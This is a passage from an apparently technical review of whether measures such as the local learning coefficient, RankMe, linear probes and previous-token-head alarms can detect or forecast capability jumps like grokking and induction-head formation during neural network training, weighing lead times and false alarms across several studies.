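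*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimator on simple models whose LLC is known. For a linear network that passes 100 inputs through a bottleneck of width r, the LLC should be 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87r − 0.43r², so the estimates followed the right shape but were somewhat low.

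For polynomials with up to about a thousand coefficients, the estimates also fell below the theoretical value. A likely reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are nearly zero, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss and the sampler treats them as unused. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can produce the same function on a limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

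A comparison is therefore safest between estimates made with identical settings. The order of two such estimates is more reliable than either value.

### Why a learner might suddenly switch solutions

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same function. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting. It spreads probability over all of them according to how well each explains the data, so a region of the landscape can attract probability either by fitting well or by containing a large volume of good settings. The free energy combines the two:

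F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the loss at the region's lowest point. Learning favours the region with the lowest free energy. This version omits some smaller terms.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's, but a local learning coefficient (LLC) 5 higher. With n training examples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.01n relative to A's, while its greater complexity raises it by 5 log n.

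| Training examples (n) | B's advantage (0.01n) | A's advantage (5 log n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | A, by about 4 to 1 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | B, by about 19 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | B |

As the amount of data grows steadily, nearly all of the learner's probability moves from A to B over a few hundred examples around n = 4,170. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, because the state jumps while the condition controlling it changes gradually.

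If two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower LLC. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to work out which of several algorithms with equal loss the learner would favour. Grokking resembles this case, because the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training examples.

The theory does not directly describe ordinary training, because the n in the formula counts examples, not training steps, and gradient descent follows a single path through the landscape instead of weighing all of it. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to gradient descent conjectural. The best support for the link comes from small networks that compress and reconstruct their input. According to Hoogland and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that both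 Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched abruptly between solutions in these networks, and that the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time.

Even if the analogy held exactly, the LLC would not give advance notice of a switch. Calculating the crossing point at 4,170 requires the loss and the LLC of both solutions. Before the switch, an observer can measure only solution A, because solution B is elsewhere in the landscape.

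### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights and no MLP layers. They divided training into stages at the plateaus, the points where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling, and then searched for changes in the model that matched each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What formed |
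|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Use of token positions, and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

Some of the matches are close. At the end of LM1, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to how often each token follows another in the training text. Removing token position information barely affected the model's predictions before the boundary between LM1 and LM2, but made them worse after it. Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same first four stages.

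Searching for changes after drawing the boundaries makes a match easier to find, because something is likely to change in a stage that lasts thousands of steps. But a match was not guaranteed, since the search found nothing significant in LM5.

The LLC fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler while its previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why, though they suggest that interactions between heads may play a part. In the worked example above, the LLC instead rises at the switch. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but nobody has fully explained these stages yet.

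### An early sign from a different measure

The clearest early sign in this experiment was composition between attention heads, not the LLC. During LM2, the second-layer heads that would later form part of the induction circuit started to read from the same directions in which the circuit's first-layer heads wrote. Hoogland and colleagues calculated this from the weights alone. The second-layer heads did not begin to attend like induction heads until LM4, at least 2,000 steps later.

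Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The order may be less clear-cut, since they also saw a small rise in previous-token attention in some first-layer heads during LM2. They knew which pairs of heads to follow because they had seen the finished circuit. To use composition as a warning, someone would have to compute it for every pair of heads and find out how often the score rises without a circuit forming.

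### Boundaries drawn after the fact

Hoogland and colleagues also used the completed run to find the stage boundaries. They fitted a smooth curve to all the LLC estimates and looked for places where its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. During training, an observer cannot yet tell whether a pause in the curve is a boundary or noise, and can recognise a peak only after the LLC has fallen for a while.

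The result also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much smoothing the researchers apply and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. Once they fix these choices, a program can find the boundaries, but Hoogland and colleagues did not test one on a training run in progress.

The boundary at step 6,500 comes 2,000 steps before LM4, when in-context learning improved. But the boundary looks the same whatever comes after it, so it could serve as a warning only for someone who already knew that in-context learning was the ability after next.

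### A change that the ordinary loss did not show

A second model, a transformer with about 50,000 weights, gives the best example of a change nobody would have noticed from the loss. It was given a series of inputs x and outputs y, related by a hidden linear rule with some noise, and had to predict the next output. The rule differed between series, so the model had to infer it from context.

The LLC again divided training into five stages. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict zero, which is the best guess without using the context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the context. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, which covers the third and fourth stages, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero and the LLC fell sharply. The researchers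 found no significant change in the fifth stage.

The ordinary loss measures performance on typical inputs, so it kept improving while the model became less robust. A falling LLC would have given an observer a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't have shown what was wrong. The drop would also have come during the change, not before it.

The first two of the four boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC was not needed to find them. Measures of curvature revealed only one of the four.

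### The LLC during grokking

Cullen and colleagues studied the LLC in a setting where they could also calculate it exactly. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo a prime p. Each of the K hidden neurons squares its weighted sum, which makes the mathematics tractable. They derived two formulas:

- For a network that leaves its hidden layer at its random starting values and fits only its output layer, the LLC is at most pK/2, and at least p(2p − 1)/2. This stands for memorisation.
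- For a network that has learned useful hidden features, the LLC is K_eff(3p − 1)/2, where K_eff is the number of hidden neurons still in use. This stands for generalisation.

The theory predicts grokking if the generalising solution has a lower LLC than the memorising one, but the formulas do not establish that it does. In the main experiment, p was 53 and K, the number of neurons, was 1,024, so the memorising solution's LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100. The generalising solution's LLC is 79 for each neuron the network uses, or about 80,900 if it uses them all. This is below the upper limit for memorisation only if the network uses fewer than about 344 neurons, a third of the total.

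There is also evidence against such a small number. Networks of every width generalised, but the final LLC rose in proportion to width, so wider networks apparently did not settle on the same small set of neurons. The formula for memorisation is also limited, because it assumes that the network fits the whole addition table, including the pairs it has not seen.

The evidence for a lower LLC after grokking therefore comes from measurement. Cullen and colleagues trained networks on 40% of the table for 100,000 epochs. The LLC rose, then fell at the same time as the loss on unseen pairs. This pattern held across several values of p, network widths, learning rates and weight decay strengths. They computed the LLC from training pairs only, so someone without test data could use it to detect generalisation, as with the distance between neighbouring embeddings that Gu and colleagues proposed. But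 Cullen and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 100 epochs and did not report a lead time.

They also found that networks trained with a higher learning rate had a lower peak LLC and spent less time with training accuracy far above test accuracy. The learning rate could affect both separately, so before using the peak to predict how long that gap lasts, an observer would have to show that the peak still predicts it among runs with the same learning rate.

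Lakkapragada tested a more direct prediction, that the time between memorisation and grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among those 168, the relationship ran in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. In a second experiment, on 60 very small networks that go through several abrupt changes, even the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the changes.

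This test could not have produced a forecast, because the change in free energy is calculated partly from the LLC after grokking. The 332 networks that never grokked would have been useful for counting false alarms, but Lakkapragada computed LLCs only for the networks that grokked.

A low LLC does not by itself indicate generalisation, because differences in architecture can affect the LLC more than the difference between memorising and generalising does. Lakkapragada compared a wide network meant to memorise with a simple model built from waves on a task of fitting sine waves. The wide network had the lower LLC because so many of its weights were redundant that its effective number of weights was small.

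### Measuring one head at a time

A single number for a whole network may hide opposite changes in its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* adapts the estimator in two ways. One version disturbs only the weights of a chosen part, such as one attention head. The other measures the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the general training data.

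Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the five-stage study, applied both to the same kind of two-layer language model. The curves for different heads started out alike and then separated. When a program grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the jobs the researchers had identified independently. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple procedure, such as induction, ended with lower values than heads that had memorised many common token sequences.

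With this method, the researchers also found a difference between two induction heads that they had not known about. The heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common there. When the researchers removed each head in turn, the one with the higher LLC on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

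In another test, they measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple token sequences. The results suggested that a circuit spread over both layers predicts more complex sequences, and other methods supported this.

These findings support the claim that the LLC can direct researchers to structure nobody has described. But Wang and colleagues relied on the full curves over training, and say the final values alone would not have been enough. So far, their method can be used to learn how a finished model developed.

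### Larger models

Most of these networks are tiny, but in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC at checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The true values are unknown at that size, so they used compression as an independent check. A network that needs fewer precisely set weights should tolerate more compression.

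They proved a version of this idea for an idealised case in which someone sends a dataset by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. One way of doing this produces a message about λ log n longer than a perfect code would, where λ is the LLC and n is the number of examples. For a million examples, an LLC that is higher by 5 adds about 69 nats, or 100 bits.

Urdshals and colleagues stored the weights with fewer and fewer bits until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC generally tolerated less compression, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This suggests that LLC estimates are informative in models with billions of weights. They did not set out to test whether the LLC changes when a large model gains an ability, and their results do not show that it does.

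Estimating the LLC takes less compute than one might expect. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 GPU hours estimating it across one training run of their 3-million-weight model, but cut this to about two hours on Google's TPU chips by sampling less. They found that the compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The sampler settings also need care, since those that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

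### What an observer would still need to know

Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an alternative to measures such as those of Barak and Nanda, because it can detect a change without anyone first understanding the mechanism. The experiments support this. But the LLC shows only that something has changed, and researchers have to use other methods to find out what.

In both grokking and the language model, the LLC mostly changed at the same time as behaviour, not before it. The link between them may also not be causal, a question Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work. The LLC therefore does not yet meet Nanda's definition of a progress measure.

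Nobody in these studies counted false alarms. The researchers found no change following the plateau at the start of LM5, and in three of the five runs LM5 split into further stages. These extra boundaries could reflect unknown changes in the model or noise in the estimates, which is high late in training. The two are hard to tell apart when a measure is meant to find unexpected changes, because an alarm with no visible cause might still be correct.

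Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce a separate stage in the whole network's LLC. A narrow ability that affects a small share of the training text could therefore develop without visibly changing the curve. Measuring the LLC on text where that ability matters might reveal it, but the observer would have to know in advance which ability to look for.

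## Do changes in a network's representations come before new abilities?

The LLC describes the loss landscape, while other general measures describe a network's representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each input. RankMe estimates how many dimensions those lists use, without needing labels or knowledge of the circuit.

### Counting dimensions

To calculate RankMe, researchers run a set of inputs through the network and stack the resulting lists as the rows of a table. A standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, finds perpendicular directions in this table and gives each one a singular value, which is larger the further the rows extend in that direction. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then

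RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

With ten equal singular values, each share is 0.1, the sum is log 10, and RankMe is 10. With two singular values whose shares are 0.9 and 0.1, RankMe is about 1.4, because the representations barely extend in the second direction.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed the measure for choosing between image networks trained without labels. They found that a high value was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it, and they advised comparing only runs of the same training method.

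Some researchers calculate the shares from the variance in each direction, which is proportional to the squared singular value when the data is centred. The second example then gives 1.07 instead of 1.4. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports a much larger difference in a middle layer of a Qwen model, where one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The variance-based version gave 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, and RankMe gave 120. Some papers use the name RankMe for the variance-based version, so their values are not comparable with those from the original RankMe.

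In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo and Pythia models through training. The number of dimensions used by the models' representations first collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the final shrinking. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, and they did not test whether these changes came before particular abilities.

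### Collapse, recovery, then accuracy

Billa tested this in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*. He trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing, sorting, parity, addition, multiplication and finding remainders. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. A model counted as having learned a task once its accuracy reached 50% at three checkpoints in a row. This happened in 142 of the 144 combinations, between training steps 100 and 56,000.

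Billa calculated RankMe separately on examples of each task. It fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered. On the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders), accuracy rose only afterwards. The models learned many of the easy tasks during the fall, so RankMe gave no warning of those.

The collapse was deepest in the layers nearest the output. On the remainder task, RankMe fell to about 2 in models of every size. Billa suggests this reflects the two dimensions of a circle, as in the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. However, the models could not yet do the task when RankMe fell this low, and Nanda's main network used five circles, not one.

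In the smallest model, Billa compared RankMe with four other measures on the eight combinations of hard task and level that the model learned.

| Measure | What it describes | How often its change came first |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions used by the representations | 8 of 8 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8, but noisy |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients between batches | 8 of 8, but noisy |
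| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients between examples | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| LLC | Complexity of the solution | No discrete earlier event |

RankMe beats the next two measures because its curve is cleaner, not because it changes earlier. The LLC's score also depends on what counts as an event. The LLC peaked at around step 400, before the model had learned any of the hard tasks, and then declined continuously. Counting that peak as an event would have given the LLC a perfect score too.

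### Why coming first is not enough

The collapse happened in the same early window for every task, while the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so almost any one-time event near the start of training would come before them. In the smallest model, which learned its first hard task at step 1,600, a warning issued at step 1,000 of every run would also score 8 out of 8.

Billa classified tasks as easy or hard by when models learned them relative to the early changes in training, which makes this result even more likely. The learning rate also rose over the first 1,000 steps, so the collapse may partly reflect the training schedule. The timing in Li's models also suggests this.

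RankMe distinguished easy tasks from hard ones 93% of the time, but within either group it predicted the order in which tasks were learned only about as well as chance. Billa concludes that RankMe indicates whether an ability is coming, but not when it will come relative to others.

Even the claim that RankMe can predict whether an ability is coming is largely untested. The smallest model did not learn to multiply two-digit numbers in 100,000 steps, and Billa left this case out of the comparison. The collapse appeared on every task in every model, so RankMe presumably fell and recovered here too, which would be a false alarm.

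It may instead have been an early sign of an ability that needed more time. In another run, Billa froze the output layer of the same small model for the first 1,000 steps, and it learned the multiplication task at step 84,000. The only other case where the ability didn't appear is weak evidence, because Billa stopped the largest model at step 18,000, well before the step at which other models learned this task. None of Billa's runs made a task impossible to learn, whereas Howe's did this for induction.

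### Comparing RankMe with a finer score

RankMe's lead also shrinks or disappears when the behavioural score is more sensitive than accuracy. Billa recorded the log-probability of the correct answer, which reached the midpoint between its first and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. The next table shows how often RankMe reached its minimum before a model learned a hard task, under different definitions of learning.

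| Model size (weights) | Log-probability a quarter of the way | Log-probability halfway | Log-probability three-quarters of the way | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

The last column falls short of the 100% that Billa reports for every size, because that figure uses only the middle level of difficulty.

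Billa argues that accuracy is the right standard, since models still got only 0% to 15% of answers right when log-probability was halfway to its final value. Accuracy is a reasonable way to define having an ability, but as an early warning, RankMe should be compared with log-probability. In the 85-million-weight model, log-probability was usually halfway to its final value before RankMe reached its minimum. Some of this early gain probably came from learning simple facts about the format, such as that sums consist of digits, so log-probability might not forecast the ability well either.

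### The 49,000-step gap in Pythia

Billa also examined three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. On seven sets of prompts, including arithmetic, factual recall and grammar, RankMe collapsed within the first few hundred training steps. Billa considered these tasks easy for the two larger models and found no gap in time between the collapse and the appearance of the abilities.

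To find a harder task, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, in which the model works out the order of several objects from clues. Pythia-2.8B scored 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe on these prompts reached its lowest value at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa puts the gap at about 49,000 steps, which matches the distance from the recovery at step 1,000 to the 24% score at step 50,000. The gap would be about 142,000 steps if measured to 50% accuracy, the standard used for the small models.

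This gap is long mainly because Billa looked for an ability that arrived late. The 410-million-weight model is a better test. RankMe fell to 6.8 in that model and 7.8 in the larger one, both at step 32, but the smaller model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The same early signal therefore came before a lasting ability in the larger model and a partial, temporary one in the smaller model.

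The two models also show the limits of using a small model as a proxy for a large one. When Billa ranked the seven original prompt sets by RankMe, the order was almost the same in the 160-million-weight model as in the one 17.5 times larger (rank correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints). Part of this agreement may come from the prompts, since varied web text probably produces more varied representations than a list of similar sums in any model. The agreement also doesn't show that a small model can be used to predict which abilities a large one will gain. On logical deduction, the two models had similar RankMe values but different accuracy.

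### Information the model does not yet use

A collapse in RankMe does not show what a network is learning, so researchers often train a linear probe to find out. The probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and predicts a label, such as the correct next token. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the label in a form that is easy to extract.

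Billa trained probes on every task and found that they could often give the right token before the model could do the task. For example, just before the smallest model learned to add two-digit numbers, it got 43% of sums right, while the probe scored 75%.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because the probe's score is per token and the model's is for the whole answer. If each digit were independently right 75% of the time, a two-digit sum would be fully correct 56% of the time and a three-digit sum 42% of the time, so most of the apparent gap could come from the scoring.

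The parity task has a similar problem. The models write one character at a time, and the answer is ODD or EVEN. A probe that could only complete the spelling would guess the first letter, get the rest right, and score about 86%. Billa's probes scored between 87% and 94%. The evidence is stronger for copying five tokens, where the smallest model got no answers right and the probe got 81% of tokens right. At that rate, about a third of whole answers would be correct.

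A probe can also learn to do the task itself, using whatever information about the input remains in the hidden states. Billa notes that some probes scored highly even on models with random weights. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) measured this effect in eight language models. For one of the two properties it studied, probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained ones, so most of the score did not depend on training.

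In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls, including probes on the untrained model, on the prompt tokens alone and on random numbers. They studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Probes could tell whether the subject was singular or plural before the models learned to choose the right verb.

The delay came partly from the readout, the network's final layer, which gives token v the score

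ℓᵥ = h · wᵥ

where h is the hidden state and wᵥ is that token's row of the readout. Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000 favoured "is" when the researchers used the readout from the same checkpoint, but "are" when they used the readout from the end of training. The information was present, but the early readout did not yet turn it into the right answer.

He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the readout. A higher rate made the gap close sooner and had little effect on the final loss. A probe's lead time therefore depends partly on this learning rate, and a lead measured under one training recipe may not hold under another. The probe also needs labelled examples, so an observer has to choose in advance which ability to look for.

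### RankMe as an alarm

Wang tested whether RankMe and similar measures could warn that further training was damaging a language model. Such damage is a different event from gaining an ability, but Wang measured both lead time and false alarms, which Billa did not.

Different kinds of damage moved RankMe in different directions. Repeatedly training a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on the same eight examples raised RankMe and left the model's loss on other text 75% higher than in a healthy run. Too high a learning rate also damaged the model, but it lowered a centred version of RankMe. The most damaged model had the highest value, so a higher value was not a reliable sign of health.

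Wang therefore built an alarm that used five measures and responded to changes in either direction. For each of three random seeds, Wang split a healthy run after 300 steps into one branch that stayed healthy and three with different kinds of damage. Wang then tested the alarm on each seed, using thresholds set on the healthy branches of the other two. The alarm detected all nine damaged runs within 60 steps, but it went off earlier than a simple loss-based alarm in only one of them, by 10 steps. It also went off in all three healthy runs.

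*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also found that the loss was a better guide to performance on unfamiliar text than the effective rank of the output weights. Across the many models it measured, those with higher rank usually had lower loss, but many poor models also had high rank.

### A ratio that signals clusters

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) proposes a warning based on when hidden states can split into clusters. A small separate model tries to describe the hidden states as several clusters of equal width, with all the centres starting near the average. It learns a precision β, which is one divided by the variance of each cluster. The centres begin to separate when β exceeds

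β꜀ = 1/λₘₐₓ

where λₘₐₓ is the variance of the hidden states in the direction where they vary most. If that variance is 4, β꜀ is 0.25. At β = 0.2, each cluster has a variance of 5, wide enough to cover the data from a single centre. At β = 0.3, the variance is only 3.3, so the centres move apart. Yang's signal is the ratio β/β꜀, which passes 1 when this split becomes possible.

Yang applied the ratio to grokking on addition modulo 97, with three runs at each setting.

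| Weight decay | Step at which the ratio passed 1 | Step at which the network grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 36 | Not within 50,000 |

The ratio gives thousands of steps of warning, but it passes 1 at almost the same step whether grokking comes soon, late or not at all. In the runs without weight decay, which did not grok, it rose higher than in any run that did. Those runs may have been too short to rule out grokking, since networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to grok. The crossing also depends on the starting value of β, which Yang deliberately set low.

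Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together can forecast the jump, because the waiting time was roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. But this formula does not use the ratio. Like Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads, it predicts the timing from a setting known before training starts.

The paper's title refers to a separate experiment on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break another network's hidden states into many simpler features. Yang trained one with 2,048 features on a finished Pythia model. To measure a feature's purity, Yang took the 100 tokens that activate it most strongly and calculated the share that belong to the most common part of speech among them, such as nouns. Yang ranked the features by purity after 5% of training. The top tenth ended with an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47,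 while randomly chosen tokens would give 0.22.

The average over all active features, 0.58 in one run, is a fairer comparison for the top tenth. Early purity still helps predict final purity (rank correlation 0.41). However, the Pythia model did not change during this experiment, so the result concerns which features an autoencoder will find, not which abilities a language model will gain.

Yang's other evidence of early warning comes from an image network. After a harmful change to the training method, the ratio diverged from its healthy course at epoch 2, and the accuracy of the network's clusters diverged at epoch 10. The ratio also diverged at epoch 2 after a change that improved the final result, so it did not show whether the network would get better or worse. Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds afterwards, and acknowledges that the eight-epoch lead needs testing on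 more runs. Howe also had a promising measure that needed no labels, but its 34,200-step lead failed a test on new runs with rules fixed in advance.

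## Has anyone forecast a capability jump in advance?

An early attempt used only the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They tried to predict from the loss over the first 400 steps which networks would later answer unseen sums correctly.

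They had noticed that the training loss of networks that grok tends to oscillate. They measured this by filtering out the slow trend in the loss and adding up the squares of what remained. When they trained on half of the addition table, a map of this number across the combinations looked much like a map of accuracy on unseen sums after 10,000 steps. One of their networks took about 7,000 steps to generalise, so a reliable sign at step 400 would save most of the computation.

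Notsawo and colleagues reported the resemblance but set no threshold, so misses and false alarms can't be counted. Higher learning rates also made the loss oscillate more without leading to grokking. The learning rate and weight decay, which a researcher knows before training starts, might even predict the outcome by themselves. The method predicts only whether a network will grok within a given time, not when.

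### Rules that let a forecast fail

Howe set out to score forecasts of when a jump would happen. A program follows the measurements during training and may raise only one alarm. An alarm raised after the jump is given no lead time.

Howe chose thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on another. A rule qualified only if it raised false alarms in at most 5% of the runs without the ability, and each set had to contain at least five such runs. Howe added this minimum after fitting a rule to a set with only one such run, which made the cap meaningless. With five such runs, a 5% cap allows no false alarms.

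The runs without the ability included some that stopped too soon, some in which the network learned the wrong structure, and some in which Howe deliberately blocked the ability. For the most demanding tests, Howe published every constant in the rule before training the new networks, then scored the forecasts once.

### Thirty networks that differ only in their seed

The main experiment used an artificial language in which the current token determines how likely each next token is, except that stretches of text recur. The distance between a stretch and its repeat varied because, in an earlier design, the networks could copy by position without forming induction heads. The jump was dated from the point where repetition improved the network's predictions by at least 2 nats, meaning that the network gave the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm went off when the previous-token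 score of a first-layer head reached 0.10.

The 30 networks jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same prediction for all of them. The previous-token head and the best loss threshold ranked the networks equally well, but they differed in warning time. The head's median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training before the jump, while the worst loss alarm came 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

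A finer behavioural score also predicted the timing of the jump less well than the head did. The networks got slightly better at copying before the jump, but when they did so was unrelated to when the jump came (rank correlation −0.03). The head therefore gave information that early behaviour did not, whereas much of RankMe's lead in Billa's experiments disappeared in a similar comparison.

Howe also trained 15 networks with induction blocked, ten by removing repetition and five by using a single layer. None triggered an alarm. In the ten without repetition, the previous-token score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061.

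Howe had predicted that the head would form in those ten runs anyway. It did not. In this language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so looking at the preceding token helps only when text repeats. In the 30 main runs, the head came first even though its only use was in predicting repeated text. A separate use for the head therefore cannot be the whole reason it formed early in Howe's networks and last in those of Muşat and colleagues.

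### Intervals and blind tests

To turn the alarm into a forecast with a stated uncertainty, Howe used a method called split conformal prediction. For 15 of the 30 networks, Howe measured how far the jump fell from the alarm step plus 975, then chose a margin that should cover 90% of new runs. The margin was 150 steps either way, so the rule was

jump between (alarm + 825) and (alarm + 1,125)

All 15 of the other networks jumped inside their intervals. Without the alarm, a single interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 networks, so the alarm made the forecast almost six times as precise.

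Howe then froze the rule and tried it on new configurations. The last row of the table uses a different rule, which multiplies the alarm step instead of adding to it.

| Test | What changed | Jumps inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out networks | Random seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
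| Third blind test | New learning rate | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Howe had set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 for the first blind test. The median lead was 1,012 steps in that test and about 988 in the second. The second test used a new language from the same generator, with different probabilities for which token follows which. This is a much smaller change than moving to natural text.

### The order in public models

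Howe also measured the previous-token head in seven public series of checkpoints from three model families. In all seven, the head passed the threshold of 0.10 before copying reached 2 nats. The table gives one checkpoint from each family where the head had formed but the copying ability had not.

| Model family | Training tokens so far | Previous-token score | Copying advantage (nats) | Ability present by |
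|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

This supports the order of events in models trained on natural text, but gives only rough lead times. In OLMo-2, the ability could have appeared anywhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens. The head also triggered an alarm earlier than the best loss threshold in four of the five Pythia series.

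These checkpoints cannot show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs, because each configuration has only one run. All five Pythia series jumped between the same two checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would suggest this, because the series share a batch size and context length. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36, so a network can partly lose an ability after the jump.

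### A language that causes false alarms

The original alarm made no errors partly because the previous-token head was useful only for copying. Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the preceding one, so a network benefits from a previous-token head even when no text repeats.

Howe predicted that the alarm would fail when induction was blocked, and it did. The head formed in all ten runs and set off ten false alarms, between steps 650 and 4,400. A signal based on early improvement in copying was also unreliable on its own, briefly giving false alarms in two of ten runs.

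Requiring both signals at the same evaluation fixed this. Howe had specified this combined alarm before the experiment, and it gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability could form, it ranked the jump times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. It also gave no false alarms in the original language.

In the trap language, the head probably has little effect on when the combined alarm goes off. It tends to form early for its other purpose, so the alarm usually goes off only once copying improves. The head would then mainly cancel brief false signals from behaviour. In the original language, the head determined the timing, so which signal matters more seems to depend on the training data.

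Across all the experiments, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That is encouraging, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of giving none in 33 runs.

### From a fixed lead to a ratio

The lead stayed at about 975 steps through two changes of configuration, but other changes lengthened it. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and jump became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 2,200 steps is far outside an interval that ends 1,125 steps after the alarm.

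The ratio between the two times was much more stable. Howe pooled 80 runs, covering both languages and all the configurations so far, and found that the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the jump. Since 1/0.843 is about 1.19, the new rule is

jump step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

The interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. Those limits come from the most extreme of the 80 runs, where the alarm came 89.8% and 73.9% of the way to the jump.

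If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the forecast is 1.19 × 5,000 = 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. The fixed rule would give an interval from 5,825 to 6,125. The ratio works across a wider range of training speeds, but its interval is about four times as wide.

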